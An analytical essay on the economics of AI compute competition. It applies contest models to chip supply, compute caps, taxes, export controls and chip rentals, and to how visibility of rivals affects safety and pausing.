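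The simplest contest model can't explain the growth in spending. When r = 1 and the prize is fixed, each of two equal rivals spends a quarter of the prize, whatever compute costs. Cheaper chips would let both buy more compute for the same money. The most plausible explanation is a larger expected prize. Developers' rising revenues make that credible, but higher revenues would also encourage a developer with no rivals to invest.

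Falling costs alone could produce a boom if buyers respond strongly enough. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that AI training has used more and more compute over the past decade even as algorithms and hardware have become steadily more efficient. Companies buy more hardware when it becomes cost-effective, and no company working towards advanced AI has ever had enough of it.

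The cost of individual training runs also rose quickly, from a few million dollars for GPT-3 to reportedly as much as $100 million for GPT-4 three years later. CEPA puts OpenAI's more recent Stargate project at more than $500 billion of investment over four years and nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity, over three times the capacity OpenAI estimated it had in 2025. Anthropic's reported commitments also rose between the two versions of its prospectus, though the totals may not cover the same items.

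These plans are large enough to strain suppliers. TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, has kept its capital spending near the top of a $52 billion to $56 billion range and still warns that capacity is tight. However, we can't use a shortage to tell a contest from a boom, because strong customer demand would also cause one.

Rivals' responses to each other would be more informative than total spending.

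| Pattern | Contest | Boom without rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rises with expected sales | Yes | Yes |
| Developers buy more compute as it gets cheaper | Yes | Yes |
| Both developers spend more when their models draw level | Yes, in a race | No |
| A follower cuts back when the leader pulls ahead, even if its own sales hold up | Yes, unless each model earns enough by itself | No |

Even these tests can be ambiguous, because two developers that announce larger budgets in the same month may be responding to each other or to the same evidence of demand. The rush to build reasoning models after o1 has the same two possible explanations, since o1 was both a threat to OpenAI's rivals and evidence that such models were worth selling. A better test would be how rivals respond to an event that changes one developer's position without changing what customers want, such as a failed training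 run.

The Chinese developers provide some evidence against a pure race for one final prize. With a tenth of the leaders' compute, they are in roughly the position of B in the last row of the race table, yet they have kept training new models. Epoch AI finds that they have not fallen far behind in capability, probably because the gap in compute has not changed much. Distillation and the revenue from each new model could both explain why they continue. They may also be competing for a different prize. Epoch AI suggests that some Chinese developers may be aiming for cheap models rather than the most capable ones, and the leaders' spending discourages them much less in that market.

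## How chips are divided: markets, caps, taxes and quotas

In the examples so far, each developer could buy as much compute as it liked at a constant price. That is impossible when chip factories are running at full capacity, because each chip that developer A gets is one that B or another buyer goes without. The price then determines who gets the chips, unless a government or an agreement between rivals limits what each may buy. Unless stated otherwise, the examples still use a prize of 1,000 and r = 1, with amounts in billions of dollars.

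### A fixed supply

Suppose that sellers have S chips and that buyer i has decided to spend b_i on them. The price settles where the buyers' money pays for exactly S chips:

price = (b_1 + … + b_n) / S

Buyer i gets b_i / price chips, which is

chips_i = S × b_i / (b_1 + … + b_n)

When a fixed supply of chips sells at a single price, each buyer's share of the chips equals its share of total spending, which is Tullock's formula with r = 1. If 5 million chips are on sale and A and B each spend $100 billion, each gets 2.5 million chips at $40,000 apiece. If both spend $200 billion, each still gets 2.5 million chips, but the price doubles to $80,000 and the sellers receive another $200 billion.

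Other buyers lose chips when A and B compete in this way. Suppose universities, drug companies and other users have $100 billion to spend between them. If A and B also spend $100 billion each, the price is $60,000 per chip, and A, B and the other users as a group each get 1.67 million chips. If A and B double their spending, the price rises to $100,000. A and B then get 2 million chips each, and the other users get 1 million.

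If A and B are the only buyers, the total supply of chips, S, has no effect on their contest for customers. Each developer's compute is proportional to its share of the money spent, so S cancels out of the formula for winning. The rivals therefore spend $250 billion each, as before, and 5 million chips sell for $100,000 apiece. If the factories made 10 million chips, the price would fall to $50,000 and each developer would have twice the compute, but the odds, the spending and the sellers' revenue would stay the same. A single chip maker with no other customers would therefore have no reason to expand. In practice, chip makers have a reason to expand because they have other customers and competitors.

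Dividing chips among buyers in proportion to their bids is reasonably efficient when they use the chips for unrelated purposes. Suppose one buyer could earn 1,000 from the whole supply and another could earn 500. Total earnings would be highest if the first buyer got every chip. But each buyer holds back a little because its own bids raise the price it pays, and in equilibrium the first gets two thirds of the chips and the second gets one third. Together they earn 833, or 83 percent of the maximum. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that this figure never falls below 75 percent, as Garimidi and colleagues explain. It comes close to 75 percent when one buyer competes with many others who value the chips half as much.

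The proof assumes that each buyer's earnings depend only on its own chips. The 75 percent bound therefore doesn't apply to rivals who want the same customers, and it leaves out any harm to outsiders.

### How well the model fits the market in 2026

Supply is fixed for months at a time but grows over years. In May 2026, Anthropic needed compute urgently. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold yearly growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. It had frustrated customers by limiting how much they could use its models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists nearly one gigawatt of new capacity due from Amazon by the end of 2026, and five gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom that would start to arrive in 2027. The only large addition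 available within a month was a data center that SpaceX had already built.

Over a longer period, higher prices lead suppliers to build more chips. Suppose that each 1 percent rise in price eventually raises output by about 1 percent. If A and B double their combined spending from $200 billion to $400 billion, the price rises from $40,000 to about $57,000 per chip, and output rises from 5 million chips to 7.1 million. Each developer gets 41 percent more compute for twice the money. Their odds are still even, but more of the spending now pays for additional chips, and less goes to sellers as extra profit on chips they would have made anyway.

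Long contracts make the remaining supply more expensive. If buyers had already contracted for 4 million of the 5 million chips at $40,000 each, the same increase in spending would all go towards the last million, raising their price to $240,000 each. A developer that ordered early would pay far less per chip on average than one that had underestimated its needs.

Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. A developer that can switch among different kinds of chip is less exposed to a shortage of any one kind, but a shortage of something they all need, such as memory or manufacturing capacity at TSMC, would affect them all.

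The clearest evidence against the model is that Nvidia has a waiting list. If the price rose until nobody was waiting, losing some buyers would reduce the seller's revenue by exactly what those buyers had planned to spend. In November 2026, the United States restricted sales to foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the restrictions might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the restrictions would not affect its revenue because of the backlog of orders for advanced chips.

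Kress's claim makes sense if Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay. Suppose it sells 5 million chips at $40,000 and buyers want 6 million at that price. If a new rule excludes customers who wanted half a million, the remaining customers still want 5.5 million, so Nvidia sells as many chips as before at the same price. Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, and she spoke before the rule could have affected any sales. If she is right, a developer's share of the chips depends partly on its place in Nvidia's queue. An extra billion dollars then buys less of an advantage than the formula predicts, and the supplier's choice of customers matters more.

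### Renting chips from a rival

A developer that rents chips to a rival helps that rival win customers. Suppose A and B hold all 5 million chips. With r = 1, moving one chip from B to A raises A's chance of winning by one in 5 million and lowers B's by the same amount. If both value the prize at $1,000 billion, that change is worth $200,000 to each, so no price would leave both better off. If B values the prize at only $500 billion, giving up the chip costs B $100,000, and both gain from any price between $100,000 and $200,000.

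SpaceX was in roughly B's position in 2026. It owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and in May it agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data center, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It kept a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2, for xAI. SpaceX disclosed the terms in a prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, after a cheaper first two months, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The figure in the title of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) covers the full term, but the notice period means that Anthropic is committed to only about $4 billion at any time.

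In June, SpaceX made a similar agreement with Google. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) gives the price as $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Google designs its own chips, so renting from a competitor suggests it could not get enough of them in time. The Next Web reports that the deal gives Google about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that Google described them as bridge capacity to meet demand from business customers.

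In a market with a single price, Anthropic and Google would pay the same for similar chips. On these figures, Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU and Anthropic about $5,700. The comparison is rough because Google may be getting newer chips. SpaceX's prospectus mentions capacity at both Colossus sites, so Anthropic may be getting more than 220,000 GPUs and paying less than $5,700 for each.

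Both tenants said they needed the capacity for customers. Renting chips to serve users can free a developer's own chips for training, so the rentals may still affect the contest for training compute. The rentals also give SpaceX some power over a rival. If Grok became a stronger competitor, SpaceX could give notice and take back Colossus 1 within three months, and Anthropic might not be able to replace it that quickly.

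### Caps on compute

Where developers can buy any amount of compute at a constant price, an agreement could set a maximum for each. B still pays twice as much per unit as A. Without a cap, A buys 222 units and B buys 111, as calculated earlier. With a cap of 167 units, A has to cut back to 167, and B responds by increasing its purchase to 122.

B buys more because a smaller lead is easier to overcome. In general, B's best reply to A's compute is

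x_B = √(V × x_A / c_B) − x_A

where c_B is B's unit cost. Starting from 222 and 111, each unit that the cap takes from A adds about a quarter of a unit to B. At r = 1.25, the value measured in Hex, it adds about half a unit. Total compute still falls in both cases, but by less than the reduction in A's compute. An analyst who assumed that B would stay at 111 would overestimate what the cap achieved.

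| Cap on each developer | A's compute | B's compute | B's chance | A expects to keep | B expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 222 | 111 | 33% | 444 | 111 |
| 167 | 167 | 122 | 42% | 411 | 178 |
| 125 | 125 | 125 | 50% | 375 | 250 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 450 | 400 |

B gains from every cap in the table. A gains only from the tightest one, because a cap takes away the advantage of cheaper compute. Once the cap is low enough to make the odds even, A's expected payoff is 500 minus its spending, so it prefers a cap to none only if the cap is below 56. This suggests that a leader may reject a moderate limit and accept a drastic one, provided it believes its rival will comply. If A and B had equal costs, both would prefer any cap below 250 to none, and would prefer tighter caps to looser ones.

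In an all-pay auction, where the higher effort always wins, a cap on spending can raise the total. Che and Gale showed this for political contributions in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998). Suppose two developers, A and B, each pay 1 per unit of compute, but A values the prize at 1,000 and B at 500. Without a cap, they spend 375 between them on average, because B often spends nothing. If each is capped at 240, B can tie with A by spending the maximum. An even chance of winning is worth 250 to B, which is 10 more than it costs, so both spend 240 every time, or 480 in total.

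A looser or tighter cap would avoid this result. A cap between 250 and 500 changes how often the developers spend each amount but leaves average total spending at 375. Below 250, both developers spend exactly the cap, so total spending is twice the cap. It falls below 375 only when the cap is under 187.5. Reducing the cap from 300 to 240 would therefore increase total spending, while reducing it to 150 would cut total spending to 300.

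The effect is stronger if both developers value the prize at 1,000 but B pays twice as much for compute. A cap of 240 units then raises their total spending from 500 to 720. However, the values of r measured in games are far too low for an all-pay auction, and with r = 1 a tighter cap always reduces total compute. Che and Gale's result is a reason for caution mainly where a tiny lead wins the whole prize, as in a government contract that goes to the top-ranked model.

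### Taxes and subsidies

The effect of a tax on chips depends on whether suppliers can change their output. Suppose first that they can supply any quantity at a price of 1 per unit, and a government adds a tax of 0.5 per unit. Two equal rivals still spend 250 each, because equilibrium spending doesn't depend on the price of compute. But each now gets 167 units instead of 250, and 83 of the 250 it spends goes to the government.

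Total compute falls by a third, yet A and B expect to keep as much as before. Chip makers lose because they sell less, and customers may lose because they get weaker models. If better models enlarge the market, as developers' revenues suggest, A and B would lose too, because the tax would reduce the prize.

If supply is fixed, the same tax doesn't reduce compute at all. A and B still spend 500 on 5 million chips, so the price per chip, including tax, stays at $100,000. Sellers receive about $67,000 of that and the government receives about $33,000. Training would slow only later, if lower profits led chip makers to build fewer factories. During a shortage, a tax therefore raises money from chip makers but does little to restrain developers.

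Subsidies usually increase total compute, but the size of the increase depends on who receives them. In the example where B's unit cost is 2 and A's is 1, the two buy 333 units in total without a subsidy. If a government pays half of B's costs, each buys 250 units and the total rises to 500. If it pays half of A's costs instead, A buys 320 units, B cuts back to 80 in response, and the total is 400.

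### Compute prices and safety

Less compute doesn't necessarily make AI safer, because developers also use compute for safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built an early model of how the price of compute affects this choice. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster that harms everyone. With X_p units for performance and X_s for safety, it achieves

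performance = k_p × X_p^β

safety = k_s × X_s^α / performance^θ

where k_p and k_s are constants. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. If a developer's safety level is s, the chance that it causes no disaster is s / (1 + s), so a level of 4 means an 80 percent chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which makes β the decisiveness of the contest.

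When two identical developers compete, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the threshold at θ = 1. Suppose also that a price rise leads both developers to halve their compute for each purpose. If each had a safety level of 4 before the rise, the chance of avoiding a disaster was 64 percent. With θ = 2, the fall in performance makes safety much easier to achieve, and the chance rises to 72 percent. The chance drops to 59 percent with θ = 0.5, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of lower performance.

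Nobody has a good estimate of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which larger language models were both more helpful and more harmless, with the two improving at similar rates. They take this as a sign that cheaper compute might sometimes help safety. But the study measured the behaviour of chatbots in 2022, so it is weak evidence about systems that could cause a disaster, where safety may get harder much faster as performance rises.

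A subsidy to one developer has a less predictable effect. If it is large enough, competitors have practically no chance of winning. The subsidized developer no longer needs to race and can use its cheap compute for safety, and the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even when it goes to the somewhat more cautious of two developers, because the other cuts its safety work to keep up.

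The model's prediction of near-perfect safety depends on the assumption that the winner receives the same prize however well its system performs. That assumption looks doubtful for AI. If customers pay more for a more capable system, even a developer without rivals has a reason to use its cheap compute to improve performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

The results come from computing equilibria for many combinations of parameters, without a general proof. The model has no entry or exit, and compute is its only input. A tax could therefore promote safety in the real world only if θ were high enough and supply could respond to the price. If supply were fixed, the price developers pay would not change, and neither would their spending on safety.

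### Quotas and export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In a contest model, a restriction can raise the follower's cost per unit or cap how much it can buy. Suppose A and B both pay 1 per unit, but B may buy no more than 111. A's best reply is to buy 222, so each has the same compute and odds as when B paid 2 per unit. But B now spends 111 instead of 222 and expects to keep twice as much.

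The quota also gives B a strong reason to look for more chips elsewhere. With 111 units against A's 222, another unit would add 2 to B's expected winnings, so B would pay up to twice the normal price for a smuggled or rented one. If the quota held B to 50 units and A adjusted its own purchases in response, B would pay up to about 3.5 times the normal price.

If supply is fixed, restrictions on one buyer help its rival more directly. Suppose A has 3 million of 5 million chips and B has 2 million. If a rule stops B from getting 1 million of its chips, A gets them instead and has 4 million. With r = 1, A's chance of winning rises from 60 to 80 percent, but total compute doesn't change. Export controls can therefore widen a lead without slowing AI development overall, at least until chip makers reduce their output.

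In January 2026, the US government adopted quotas of this kind for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, and for similar processors. Chinese buyers could get at most half as many chips as Nvidia sold to American customers, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. If these were the only chips in the world and Chinese buyers took their full quota, they would have a third of the total, the same share as B in the running example. Americans could also buy newer chips that Nvidia was not allowed to sell in China, so the actual gap would be wider.

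Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions. Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, which is hard to guarantee when factories are full. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country.

Each buyer also had a limit. In May, unnamed sources told reporters that about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). According to licensing data that a committee of the US House of Representatives released in November, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips for companies linked to China by 11 May, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell (Báo Quảng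 Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*, 2026).

The same data show a weakness of per-buyer limits. Alibaba had permission for 75,000 chips, while Tencent and its subsidiaries had permission for 150,000, twice the reported limit. Tencent may have counted as two buyers, though there could be another explanation. A company can get more chips under a per-buyer quota by counting as two buyers, but it would gain nothing by splitting up if chips were divided according to spending.

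China's import restrictions were tighter than the American quota. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use domestic chips, had not let them in. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but gave no reason. When two governments limit the same trade, the stricter limit determines how many chips arrive, so loosening the other has no effect.

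Chinese developers had also avoided the controls by renting chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Tencent agreed to a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips. This was legal at the time because the US Commerce Department held that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export. The contest model predicts this response, because a quota makes an extra chip worth more to B than its ordinary price.

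The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, said the November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS (2026)). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is measured in total processing performance, the combined computing speed of the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million, at one data center or across several that share work.

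That threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's agreement covers twenty times as many chips, and its B200s are faster. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days from then to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers the use of rented chips to train models for Chinese companies. A company therefore can't avoid the rule simply by hiring someone else to do the training.

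Suppliers must also get licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The government considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on. Chips for recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, are exempt. That gives companies an incentive to describe other work as recommendations, since the same chips can often do both.

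Chinese firms may still be able to avoid the rule by renting chips inside the United States. Tan pointed out in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this, because selling chips to an American company is not an export. The November rule applies to exports and later transfers, so it may not reach data centers in the United States. Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had previously supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this suggested the bureau thought it needed a change in the law.

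The controls could tighten or loosen further. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without saying what they would be. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November he saw no need yet for more restrictions on older Nvidia chips. Tan argues that an early ban on renting would use up a threat that could be more useful later, and would push China to develop its own chips faster. In the model, faster chip development would gradually lower B's unit cost and undo the restriction's effect.

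### Moving effort to other inputs

Renting replaces one source of chips with another. Developers can also respond to a limit by putting more effort into algorithms, data or inference, which weakens the limit more the better these substitute for training compute.

Suppose developers A and B can raise their effective compute by buying chips or by paying for research into better algorithms, but a dollar of research adds half as much as a dollar of chips. Without a limit, each spends 250 on chips and nothing on research. If an agreement caps spending on chips at 50 each, research becomes worthwhile, and each developer spends 150 on it. That research is equivalent to 75 of chips, which brings each developer's effective compute to 125. The cap cuts chip purchases by four fifths but effective compute by only half, and each developer saves just 50, because its total spending falls from 250 to 200.

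The result is different if chips and research make each other more useful. Suppose effective compute is the square root of the product of chips and research. Each developer then spends 125 on chips and 125 on research. If the agreement caps chips at 50, effective compute falls from 125 to 79. Each developer still spends only 125 on research, because each dollar of research now achieves less.

AI research seems to be partly a substitute for chips and partly dependent on them. A more efficient training method saves chips, but researchers need chips to find and test it, so a limit on all of a developer's chips would slow its research too. If the limit covered only the final training run of each model, the developer could use the chips it saved to run more experiments, and it could substitute research for chips much more easily.

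Better data can also substitute for chips. Distillation helps a follower more than a leader, so a cap on training compute that applied equally to both might favour the follower, unless the leader kept its best models private.

A limit on training compute alone would encourage developers to use more compute for inference, which can partly replace training, as it did in Hex. This would be expensive for a developer with millions of customers, because it would pay the extra cost each time someone used the model. A developer that wanted a strong model for a few valuable tasks, such as its own AI research, might be willing to pay. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict both training and inference, but it would also restrict services that pose little danger.

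Any fixed limit on training compute also becomes looser as algorithms improve. At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume, effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year even if training compute stays the same. To hold effective compute constant, an agreement would have to cut the limit by almost two thirds every year, which would leave it at 13 percent of its original level after two years.

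## What rivals do when they can see each other

Any limit on compute requires developers to reveal something about what they own or how they use it. Whether this makes the competition less intense depends on what their rivals can see. A developer may see how much a rival has committed to spend, how capable the rival is, or whether the rival has stopped training, and each of these gives the developer a different reason to speed up or slow down.

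### Committing first, in public

Suppose A commits to a budget, and B sees it before choosing its own. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987), Avinash Dixit showed that A spends more than it would if both chose at the same time if it is the favourite, and less if it is the underdog. The favourite is the player with the better chance of winning when both choose at the same time.

The table uses the earlier example, with a prize of 1,000 (in billions of dollars), r = 1, and a compute cost per unit of 1 for A and 2 for B.

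| Who commits first | A's compute | B's compute | A's chance | A expects to keep | B expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 222 | 111 | 67% | 444 | 111 |
| A, the favourite | 500 | 0 | 100% | 500 | 0 |
| B, the underdog | 188 | 63 | 75% | 563 | 125 |

A gains by committing to more compute because B then cuts back, which is the discouragement effect. If B committed to more, A would buy more in response, so B does better by committing to less. In this example, an early public commitment by A, the leader, raises total compute by half, while one by B, the follower, lowers total compute by a quarter and leaves both better off.

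With two equal developers, neither gains from moving first, because when both spend 250, a small change in one's budget does not change the other's best reply. With three equal developers, the first mover gains by raising its spending from 222 to 375. The other two cut theirs to 188 each, and total spending rises from 667 to 750.

A commitment has this effect only if it is hard to reverse. Once B had dropped out, A would want to cancel most of its 500 units, and B's managers would expect it to. Anthropic's non-cancellable computing contracts, disclosed in its prospectus, come close to such a commitment, though rivals can't tell from them how much of the compute is for training.

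### Seeing a rival's capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers that can go faster by neglecting safety. Each developer has a capability score, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. Each developer then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its final score is its capability minus s. The developer with the highest final score wins and releases its system, which avoids a disaster with probability s.

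Suppose the maximum score is 2 and each developer considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If neither developer knows any score, even its own, both choose full safety. If each knows only its own score, it sets its safety level at half that score. If both scores are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. For example, a leader with a score of 1.5 can give up only 0.2 for safety when its rival has 1.3, because the rival could abandon safety and perform at 1.3.

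| Scores | Risk if nobody knows any score | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both scores are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the average risk rises when developers learn their own scores, and rises again when the scores become public. A developer that learns its score is low takes more risks to make up for it. When scores are public, developers that are far apart can take fewer risks, but those that are close together cut safety so sharply that the average risk still rises. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more developers, or greater enmity between them, can raise the danger.

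The first column is mainly a baseline, since a real developer has some idea of how good its own models are. The practical choice is between the other two columns.

### How luck changes the effect

In that model, a rival with the slightest advantage is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck by applying the difference form of the contest success function to performance, with a decisiveness parameter m. When m is lower, neglecting safety gives less of an advantage.

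With m = 5 and both scores public, the risk for the developers with scores of 1.5 and 1.3 falls from 80 to 58 percent. For the pair with scores of 1.5 and 0.3, the risk rises from 0 to 8 percent because the weaker and less careful developer now sometimes wins. Two developers with equal scores choose a safety level of 2/m, so they cut no corners if m is 2 or less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared private and public scores for a maximum score of 1.44 and slightly less enmity. Public scores were more dangerous only when m, which sets how decisive a lead is, was above about 6. When m is 6, a developer with a lead of 0.1 has a 65 percent chance of winning, and one with a lead of 0.5 has a 95 percent chance. In less decisive races, publishing the scores reduced the average risk, because developers with very different scores became more careful and those with similar scores had less to gain from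 taking risks.

We can translate m into the r of Tullock's formula. If performance is the natural logarithm of effective compute, then m equals r, and full safety reduces a developer's effective compute by 63 percent. In that case, the threshold of 6 is far above the values of r measured in games, which suggests that publishing capabilities would make developers safer. But if full safety reduced effective compute by 99 percent, and capabilities were spread out in the same proportion, the threshold would be an r of about 1.3, close to the value for Hex. Nobody knows how much full safety would reduce effective compute for advanced AI, so it is uncertain which case applies.

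*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, argues that whether openness is safer depends on how AI advances. If progress comes from running known algorithms on more chips, a small lead may be decisive, and it could be safer for developers to hide their capabilities. If nobody knows which ideas will work, a small lead is less decisive and openness is safer. On this argument, publishing compute figures would be most dangerous when compute best predicts who will win.

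The draft also covers disasters that the losing developer can cause. Each developer then bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so both choose less safety.

Historical cases give the theory mixed support. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 as public proof that a rival was close. The United States hurried its own programme, which failed to launch a satellite in December but succeeded in January. They attribute the missile race of the same period to a lack of information. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, compared with its own 40.

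The American build-up did not slow at that point, as it should have if knowing about a large lead calmed the leader. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Similarly, Emery and colleagues cite an account that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. A government may have reasons to continue that a two-player race model leaves out, such as a third rival or the momentum of a large programme.

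A country that learns it is far behind doesn't always become more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that may deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. A state that is behind waits to deploy until it has caught up if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. But between bitter enemies, a larger gap raises the risk, according to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

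### Seeing that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask whether firms could stop without an agreement if they could see each other stop.

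In the model, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and neither can restart. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur only while at least one of them is advancing. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues as long as its profit grows at a faster rate than the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters occur.

In the leading example, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows with its own technology. If technology is the logarithm of effective compute, Tullock's formula gives this share. Suppose that r = 1, the prize grows by 30 percent a year, and the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year (all continuous rates). If a firm is level with its rival and advances alone, its profit grows by 80 percent a year, with 30 points coming from the growing prize and 50 from its growing market share. The hazard reaches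 80 percent a year after about 3.5 years, and neither firm advances for longer than that.

The bound holds because, at 3.5 years, a firm would rather stop than advance further, even if its rival stayed where it was. If firm A stops, firm B sees this immediately and stops too. A therefore risks nothing by stopping first, and neither firm goes further.

In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm stops between a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is where a monopolist would stop (1.9 years in this example). A monopolist stops earlier because it already has most of the market and gains less share by advancing. The upper bound rises with decisiveness (r), from 2.6 years at the value for Connect Four to 3.8 years at the value for Hex.

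Perfect monitoring is not enough to make this race safe. In one equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, both firms continue to the upper bound, by which point the probability of a disaster is 78 percent. The probability is 44 percent by the point where a monopolist would stop.

The bound also depends on the rule that a firm can't resume once it has stopped. According to the paper, if firms could resume, the threat of a restart could sustain racing beyond the bound or support an earlier stop.

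### When the news arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If news arrives at rate ω, the average delay is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped loses customers to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues.

If the delay in detection is long enough, endless racing becomes an equilibrium. Each firm keeps racing because it expects that if it stopped, the other would continue until it heard the news, possibly too late. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did too. With time measured in years, the discount rate is 10 percent and the hazard rate is 100 percent, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. Endless racing is then an equilibrium when the average delay exceeds 15 years. There are also equilibria at such delays in which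 the firms stop, so slow detection doesn't make endless racing inevitable.

With faster detection, the firms do stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. The firm that stops second gains a small lead during the delay. As the delay shrinks, this lead becomes less valuable, while the cost of further racing stays the same. Under certain conditions, the firms provably overshoot the upper bound by an average of at most order 1/ω. Once detection is fast, halving the delay therefore roughly halves the largest possible average overshoot.

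For the same example, their formula limits the average overshoot to about five months if news takes a week to arrive on average, and to 15 days if it takes a day. It gives no limit if the average delay exceeds 20 days. These figures are conservative, since every equilibrium in this example ends in a stop if the delay is under 15 years.

### When a rival may never stop

Firms may also doubt that their rival would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that each firm either is rational or never stops. Suppose A thinks there is an 8 percent chance that B is rational. The table shows A's expected payoff from four plans, in years of its current profit. If B is rational, it stops immediately under the first two plans, but under the third it waits for proof that A has stopped.

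| Average delay | Stop together now | Wait for proof that B has stopped | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of three years, A would rather stop at the same time as B than wait for proof that B has stopped, so two rational firms can both stop at the start. With a delay of one year, proof comes soon enough that each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first, so both race forever. With a delay of three months, stopping first is better than never stopping, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

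As detection gets faster, one way of stopping therefore becomes impossible before another becomes possible. At this level of trust, the first is lost when the average detection delay falls below about 2.3 years, and the second becomes available when it falls below about seven months.

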